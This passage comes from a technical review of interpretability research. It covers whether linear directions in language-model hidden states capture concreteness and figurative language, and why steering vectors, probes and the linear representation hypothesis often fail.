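The judges, however, rated figurativeness rather than concreteness. They were told to judge each sentence as a whole, not any particular noun. In some of the published examples, the more literal sentence has less concrete nouns. One original sentence describes an apology as a bridge that mends a relationship. After the push towards the concrete end, Llama wrote that the apology "provided a way to heal their relationship", which is more literal but replaces the bridge with an abstract noun. The push towards the abstract end turned a factory that shut down into one that "closed its door", which adds a visible object. Ghosh and Jiang caution that the two properties are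 not equivalent. If these examples are typical, moving towards the concrete end may make the vocabulary less concrete. Averaging the concreteness ratings of the nouns in each rewritten sentence would show whether it does.

The axis may still represent concreteness. Steering towards the concrete end might make the model read *bridge* as a physical bridge, then rephrase the sentence because that reading makes no sense. But an axis running from literal to figurative use would be a simpler explanation for the same rewrites, and the steering results can't show which explanation is right.

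The study also did not test a push of the same size in a random direction, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the model in any direction. This matters more for the push towards literal text, where unsteered rewriting already succeeds 39 to 52% of the time and a disturbance that made the model drop a phrase could easily remove the figurative part. A random push might also cause odd wording that judges take for a figure of speech. The steered sentence "Suspense engulfed the city for the electoral results later that day" is figurative, but it is not good English, and it no longer reports that an announcement was due. The researchers mention that stronger pushes often led to random noise, but they did not report scores for fluency or for whether the rewritten sentences kept their meaning.

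Differences between the models are also hard to interpret because the researchers used a push of 40 for all four, which is a larger relative change in a model with short hidden states than in one with long ones.

### Random pushes and metaphor directions

Two other studies from 2026 steer models towards figurative language and test some of what the work above did not. Neither is a replication, because neither uses a concreteness axis.

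Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) did run the random control in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*. They computed a difference of means between figurative texts and literal image captions, separately for idiom, metaphor, irony and sarcasm in up to six languages. They then pushed four models along these directions while the models continued a literal caption, and another language model judged whether each continuation contained the intended figure of speech. They scaled each push to the typical length of the hidden states at that layer, which makes the models easier to compare.

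Averaged over the 24 combinations of model and language, the intended figure appeared in 11.3 per cent of continuations without steering, 11.4 per cent with a random push of the same size and 20.1 per cent with the computed direction. Random pushes had little effect on average, but with Qwen3-8B in English the random push raised the rate from 10.2 to 13.8 per cent, compared with 21.9 per cent for the computed direction. These results make it less likely that disturbance explains the concreteness results, but they do not replace the missing control, because the concreteness test used a different task, rewriting sentences, and a different push.

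Liu and colleagues also found that directions transfer between languages. Across 408 combinations of model, figure of speech and language pair, a direction computed in one language raised the rate of the intended figure in another from 12.1 to 20.4 per cent. In a test on English and Chinese, directions averaged from the other figures of speech also raised that rate, so part of a direction's effect is not specific to one figure, such as metaphor or irony. Some of the effect may come from genre, because the image captions differ from the figurative texts in more than figurativeness. When the team replaced the captions with literal examples from the same sources as the figurative ones, the gains remained positive on average.

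In *The Geometry of Metaphor*, Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026) asked seven models to label short sentences, such as *the welcome is warm*, as literal or metaphorical, and then tried two ways of correcting the wrong labels. Adding the difference of means between metaphorical and literal sentences to the hidden state corrected 67 per cent of them on average. Replacing the hidden state's position within a trained subspace of 16 or 32 dimensions corrected 69 per cent. For metaphor, a single direction does about as well as a much larger subspace, although the best method varied from model to model.

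They also compared the difference of means with the weights of a logistic regression trained on the same hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B. On their score for how strongly a push changes the model's answer, pushing adjectives from literal to metaphorical scored 0.471 with the difference of means and 0.051 with the regression weights. This is what one would expect if regression weights point partly along coordinates that only help to cancel noise. It supports Ghosh and Jiang's decision to build their axis from differences of means rather than the probe.

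In free text, Li and colleagues found that steering towards metaphor worked more often than steering towards literal meaning in all seven models, the opposite of the asymmetry in the concreteness study. They had the models explain what an adjective means in a given sentence, and added five times the difference of means at every token the model wrote. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B explained *icy* in a sentence about pavement as "extremely cold and slippery", and with steering as "extremely cold and unfriendly". According to an automatic judge, steering made 44 per cent of Llama's literal explanations metaphorical and 3 per cent of its metaphorical ones literal.

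The two results need not conflict, because the tasks favour different outcomes. An instruction to rewrite clearly and naturally already removes about half of the figures of speech, so pushing the model towards literal text adds to the prompt's effect. When the task is to explain an adjective, the phrase itself can limit the possible readings. Li and colleagues point out that *warm coffee* can easily take on a figurative meaning, while *a warm welcome* has hardly any literal one. The effect of moving a model along such a direction therefore depends on which readings the prompt and the sentence allow, and a success rate from one task is a poor guide to the next.

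## What does a direction show about what a model represents?

When researchers find a direction that orders words the way people do, they often conclude that the model represents the corresponding psychological dimension. That conclusion can mean several things, some of which need much more evidence than others. The table lists six claims, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that falls short |
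|---|---|---|
| One can read the ratings off the vectors | A good correlation on words that had no part in finding the direction | A good fit to the words used to find it |
| The direction is stable | Other methods, seed words and texts lead to nearly the same order of words | A good correlation for one direction |
| Changing it changes the output | Pushes along it have the intended effect, and random pushes of the same size do not | A successful probe |
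| The model relies on it in ordinary use | Removing it harms tasks that need the property and spares the others | Successful steering |
| Its content is the psychological dimension itself | It still orders words correctly where the dimension and its usual companions come apart | Success on words where they go together |
| It matches how people represent the dimension | It predicts people's errors, hesitations and changes of judgement between contexts | A good correlation with average ratings |

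A direction's stability is better judged by what it does than by its angle, because the angle can change a good deal with little effect. Wartena's two directions for concreteness were about 52 degrees apart, yet they put nouns in nearly the same order. Similarly, Braun (2025) found in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering vectors computed from seven kinds of prompt pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well.

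### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent features as directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 149 new papers using the phrase in 2024 and 447 in 2025. The strong version, that every feature is a direction, is false, since language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute, because finding one feature that isn't a direction doesn't show that no others are. Lee and colleagues argue that a testable claim has to specify the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the dataset. The dataset can change the result considerably: GloVe vectors solved 75 per cent of the analogies in one test and under 30 per cent in a larger one.

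Park and colleagues gave the hypothesis a precise form. In their account, a language model predicts the next word y after a text x with the probability

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

where λ(x) is the final hidden state and γ(y) is a fixed vector for the word y. A concept is anything that can vary while everything else stays the same, such as whether a word refers to a man or a woman. They distinguish three senses in which a model could represent a concept linearly, and different tests address each.

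| Sense | Claim for the concept male–female | Tests that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace | The steps from *king* to *queen* and from *man* to *woman* are parallel | Whether seed pairs point the same way; arithmetic with word vectors |
| Measurement | A linear probe on the hidden state gives the odds of *queen* against *king* | Correlations with ratings; linear probes |
| Intervention | Adding a fixed vector changes the gender of the output and nothing else | Steering, with checks for off-target effects |

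Park and colleagues prove that the three are connected. Suppose the differences between paired word vectors are all positive multiples of one vector, γ_W. Then

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king)) = α λ(x) · γ_W

for some positive α that depends on the pair, so the shared direction is also a probe. Now take a vector λ_W whose dot product with γ_W is positive, and whose dot product is zero with the corresponding vector of every concept that can vary independently of gender. Adding cλ_W to the hidden state raises the log-odds of *queen* over *king* by cα(λ_W · γ_W). It leaves the log-odds of the French *roi* over the Spanish *rey* unchanged, because the difference between those two words is a multiple of a vector at right angles to λ_W.

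"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, including small–big and frequent–infrequent. For each word pair, it projected the difference between the two words' vectors onto a concept direction computed from the other pairs. The projections were clearly larger than those of 100,000 random word pairs for every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts. A French–Spanish direction computed from word pairs also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the male–female direction did not. Adding a large enough multiple of the gender vector to the model's representation of "Long live the" made *queen* the most likely next word and moved *king* out of the top five.

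These results do not carry over directly to psychological dimensions. The theory covers concepts with two values, whereas concreteness is a matter of degree. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) states the assumption in a form that suits ratings better, with the projection rising with the degree to which a text has the property. The theory also relies on pairs of words that differ in only one respect, and concreteness has no such pairs. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* avoids this requirement by scaling differences between hidden states to length one and combining them. Lee and colleagues stress that the proofs apply only to the last layer. The concreteness steering experiments intervened in earlier layers, so the evidence for those layers has to be experimental.

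### Changing the output and using the direction

Steering shows that the output responds to a push. It leaves open whether the model depends on that direction when nobody is pushing.

A direction can be a good probe for concreteness and successfully steer the text even if the model never uses concreteness. For example, a hidden state could have two coordinates. The first is high for concrete words, but the later layers ignore it. The second is always zero in ordinary text, but raising it would make the output more literal. The direction (1, 1)/√2 orders words by concreteness because of the first coordinate, and pushing along it changes the text because of the second.

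Deleting the direction would not reveal the problem, because deletion turns the hidden state (x, 0) into (x/2, −x/2), which changes the second coordinate and therefore the output. A difference of means between concrete and abstract words avoids the problem, since it is zero on any coordinate that never varies. An unpenalised regression can still have it, because the regression can put any weight on such a coordinate without changing the fit.

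*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) measures the effect of a deletion on the model's next-word predictions, without training a separate classifier. In its experiments, erasing a linear subspace removed most of the information about whether a verb is singular or plural, and about some opinions expressed in restaurant reviews. For at least one concept, in two language models, changing the position within the subspace also gave precise control over the generated word. Claims about what a model ordinarily uses need this kind of evidence, but these experiments concern grammar and opinions. The nearest equivalent for concreteness is the experiment in which Yao, Duan and colleagues switched off units in two models and measured how well the models rated words for concreteness. A model could lose that ability and still write about concrete and abstract things as it did before.

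### Is the content what the label suggests?

A researcher's name for a direction can be slightly wrong even when the direction is real and the model uses it. Lee and colleagues discuss an example from the board game Othello, in which one player has black pieces and the other has white. Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on a model that had learned to predict moves. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right 62 to 75 per cent of the time. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent reached 99 per cent accuracy.

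The model represented the board linearly, but in different terms from those the researchers first tried. Similarly, a direction that correlates only moderately with human ratings, like many of those that Grand and colleagues tested, may represent something other than the rated dimension. A correlation of 0.5 with danger ratings could come from a noisy danger direction or from a clean direction for something else.

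Park and colleagues identify another way the label can be wrong. If French texts were more often about men, a probe trained to detect French would also learn to use signs of gender. Their own direction would avoid this problem because it is computed from word pairs that differ only in language. Concreteness ratings correlate with many other properties, including part of speech and topic, and controls can rule out only some of them. Even perfect controls would not settle what to call the direction, because raters gave more weight to sight and touch than the official definition of concreteness does.

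### From embeddings to the mental lexicon

Grand and colleagues draw a conclusion about people as well as embeddings. They write that the knowledge they recovered "must be stored in the mental lexicon", the part of memory that holds what a person knows about words. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People track how often words occur together, accurately and from early childhood, so these patterns are part of the mental lexicon.
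2. Word embeddings come from such patterns alone, and they contain knowledge about the size of animals, the danger of sports and so on.
3. The mental lexicon therefore contains that knowledge too.

Storing data is different from storing what someone could compute from it. A person who has memorised the temperature on every day of last year has enough information to work out whether Tuesdays were warmer than Fridays, but may not know. Grand and colleagues had to compress word patterns into vectors and build a size direction from seed words to get the sizes of animals. They do not show that people do anything equivalent.

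People may also have too little data. The GloVe vectors came from about 42 billion words of text, which would take about 5,750 years to get through at 20,000 words a day. Someone could be very good at tracking the words they encounter and still lack the counts that the size direction depends on.

Agreement with human ratings also doesn't show that people's memory for words represents size. People have seen horses and mice, and their writing reflects the animals' sizes, so their ratings and texts would agree about size even if their memory for words contained no information about it.

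Grand and colleagues reply to this last point that their conclusion holds "even without conjecturing about learnability", meaning that it does not matter where people first got the knowledge. If patterns in the lexicon contain the knowledge, then so does the lexicon, perhaps as a duplicate of what people learned by looking. This answers the objection about horses and mice well, but it still treats what one could compute as if it were stored.

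Their better evidence comes from people who have been blind from birth. These people know which colours are similar and distinguish verbs such as *look*, *see* and *glance*. They cannot have learned this by sight, so people can evidently get some perceptual knowledge from language. But blind people also learn from explicit statements, such as that a lime is greener than a lemon, and it is unclear how much of their knowledge comes from word patterns. This evidence makes the conclusion about the lexicon plausible for some kinds of knowledge but does not establish it for the 52 combinations the study tested.

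One could test the conclusion by examining errors in the projections. Suppose an embedding places an animal too high on the size scale. If people who have to answer quickly make the same mistake, even after allowing for the animal's actual size, they are probably drawing on patterns similar to those in the embedding.

### Ordering by perceptibility without perceiving

Grand and colleagues acknowledge that word embeddings have no connection to perception, movement or feeling. An embedding can place *elephant* above *mouse* on a size scale, but only through relations between words. Concreteness is a clearer example, because a program with no sight or touch can still rank *couch* above *justice* on a concreteness scale.

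Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Language writ large* holds that language models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, which lets people connect words to the things they refer to. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that this does not automatically disqualify language models as models of the mind, and recommends looking for measurable differences on concepts where perception ought to matter.

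Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, looked for such differences in about 4,400 English words. They gave four models from 2023 nearly the same instructions that human raters had received for two sets of norms. Seven of the rated dimensions were not tied to a particular sense or body part: valence, arousal, dominance, size, gender, concreteness and imageability. Six measured how strongly people experience a thing through a particular sense, including the sense of the body's internal state. Five measured how strongly they experience it through actions of a particular body part, such as the hand or the foot.

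The researchers compared how well each model agreed with individual raters with how well the raters agreed with each other. The table gives the number of dimensions on which they found no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

| Model | Training data | No particular sense or body part (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Body parts (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
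| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The text-only models reached human-level agreement on some of the more general dimensions, but not on any question about a specific sense or action. GPT-3.5's ratings correlated with average human ratings at 0.90 for valence and 0.71 for concreteness, and GPT-4's correlated at 0.93 for both.

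Xu and colleagues class concreteness as non-sensorimotor because the question used to rate it names no sense, even though the question is about perception. A text-only model can therefore be passable at judging whether something can be perceived but much worse at judging how strongly it smells. A concreteness direction may likewise separate things that can be perceived from things that can't, but carry little information about what perceiving them is like.

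Xu and colleagues suggest that images explain part of GPT-4's advantage. The more closely a dimension was linked to sight in human ratings, the more GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5. This link accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in improvement across the 18 dimensions, and for 26 per cent when they compared Gemini with PaLM. But the models in each pair also differ in other ways, and the companies have published few details of their training. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, which works only with text, performs about as well as GPT-4, so images cannot be the only way to reach that level.

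Prompted ratings can also understate what a model's hidden states contain, as the probes for concreteness showed. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites evidence that training a model further on some of the human sensory ratings substantially improves its own ratings. The model may have already had the information without expressing it, or it may have learned it from the human ratings.

*The Grounding Gap* (2026) asks people and models to list properties of a concept freely instead of rating it. Across 21 models, it reports a large and consistent gap between models and people in how they tie abstract concepts to experience. It also reports internal features in Gemma models related to the senses, internal states and social life, so these models seem to hold some relevant information without using it as people do. A direction could predict ratings well despite this gap, so a good correlation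 is weak evidence of a human-like representation.

Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, note that current theories of human memory for meaning give a role to both language and bodily experience. So a model trained on text could match the part of human knowledge that comes from language and miss the rest.

### Why steering vectors are unreliable

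Steering often works on average but fails on some individual inputs. Earlier studies that Braun reviews found that the same vector can have no effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others, and that some behaviours hardly respond to steering. Steering vectors also tend to work less well when the wording of the prompt changes.

Braun investigated the reasons using Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about a chatbot's behaviour and personality. Each steering vector was the average difference between hidden states for answers that show a behaviour and answers that do not. Two properties of the training examples predicted how reliably a vector would work. One was how closely the individual differences pointed in the same direction as their average, which is much the same idea as the PairDir check on seed words. The other was how well the two groups of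 examples separated along the vector.

Braun concludes that steering fails when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also assume that models represent concepts as straight lines, but they attribute steering failures to overlap between concepts. If a model has more independent concepts than dimensions, some of them must overlap under any choice of geometry.

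They start from the ideal step for one input, which leads from its hidden state to one that expresses the target concept in fluent text. That step is a sum of contributions from many concepts. Suppose it is (1, 0) for two sentences. In the first, the target concept contributes (0.5, 0.5) and all other concepts together contribute (0.5, −0.5). In the second, these contributions are swapped. A steering vector computed from many examples will be slightly off for any one sentence, say (1, 0.3). This error strengthens the target concept in the first sentence, where it points towards that concept's contribution, but weakens it in the second, where it points towards the contribution of the other concepts.

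The ideal step is the axis of the cylinder in the name. The errors lie in a plane at right angles to the axis, and only some sectors of the plane help. Gao and colleagues prove that one can estimate the size of the error from the ideal step, but not its sector, because different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same step. They report finding this structure for 100 concepts in several models. The proof concerns what one can infer from differences between hidden states, so one can still find out whether the push works by trying it on a sentence.

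Braun's results fit both explanations, since curvature and overlap would each make the training differences point in different directions. If the representation is curved, the best direction for steering should depend on where the input already lies on the dimension, whereas if concepts overlap, it should depend on what else the sentence is about. Comparing the best directions for sentences that match in one of these respects and differ in the other would help to distinguish the two explanations.

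### Words that move with their context

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, question whether a concept has a fixed position at all. They placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt and in five others, which drew attention to the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes or general knowledge about it. For each word w and prompt τ they computed the shift

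φ(w, τ) = r(w, τ) − r(w, τ₀)

where r is the word's hidden state and τ₀ is the neutral prompt. If context moved all words in the same way, these shifts would be parallel. In their main analysis, the first principal component of the shifts explained only 7 to 15 per cent of the variance.

Hu and colleagues conclude that no single vector captures the effect of context, but their other measure shows that the shifts have a good deal of movement in common. The average squared angle between a shift and the mean direction was 0.43 to 0.75 square radians, so a typical shift was 38 to 50 degrees from the mean, whereas unrelated directions would be about 90 degrees apart. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first, which would hide any movement that all the words share. Some of that shared movement may only reflect the wording of the prompt.

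Concrete words move more predictably than abstract words. In the four models reported in detail, they stayed closer to the mean direction, with rank correlations between −0.21 and −0.41. The researchers chose words for which concreteness was nearly unrelated to how crowded a word's neighbourhood is, which rules out crowding as a confound. A direction computed from a single prompt may therefore be less dependable for *justice* than for *chair* when the context changes.

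The relations between the shifts were more stable than the shifts themselves. Hu and colleagues used information about which words moved alike in one model to predict the shifts of held-out words in another model better than chance. They propose that concepts can change position while keeping stable relations to one another. On this view, steering with one vector is a useful approximation that discards meaningful differences between words.

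A word's vector can move with context without changing the word's position on a dimension. If context moves *justice* at right angles to the concreteness direction, its projection onto that direction does not change. The dimension is stable if a direction found with one prompt still ranks words correctly with the others, but Hu and colleagues did not test this.

### Interpreting, auditing and steering in practice

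The demonstrated use of a direction is to estimate where many words or sentences lie on a dimension on average. Individual positions are much less trustworthy, especially in the middle of a scale. Anyone who reports a direction should name the model, layer, rating norms and word list, since a result for one combination may not hold for another. Grand and colleagues suggest that the structure of embeddings could one day yield a principled inventory of human concepts, but their method cannot supply it because the researcher has to choose a dimension before looking for it.

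An auditor may check a model for an unwanted association, such as one between gender and profession. A clear pattern along a gender direction shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to rank job applicants. Finding no pattern is only weak evidence that the association is absent, because the auditor may have tested the wrong layer or, as with the Othello pieces, the wrong description of the property. Deletion experiments like those in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* can test whether the model uses the information, but the auditor also needs to test the model's actual decisions.

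Steering has well-established average effects on many behaviours, but it has not been shown to control a particular output reliably. A useful evaluation would report how often a push works, how often it backfires, what a random push of the same size does, and whether the text stays fluent. Braun's two predictors could save effort by identifying behaviours that are unlikely to respond. However, the evidence for them comes from one model and one steering method, and Gao and colleagues cite work in which separation did not consistently predict success. Braun hopes that methods designed for non-linear representations will be more reliable. Park and colleagues say that simple linear tools may be enough to interpret and control models if the linear representation hypothesis is true.
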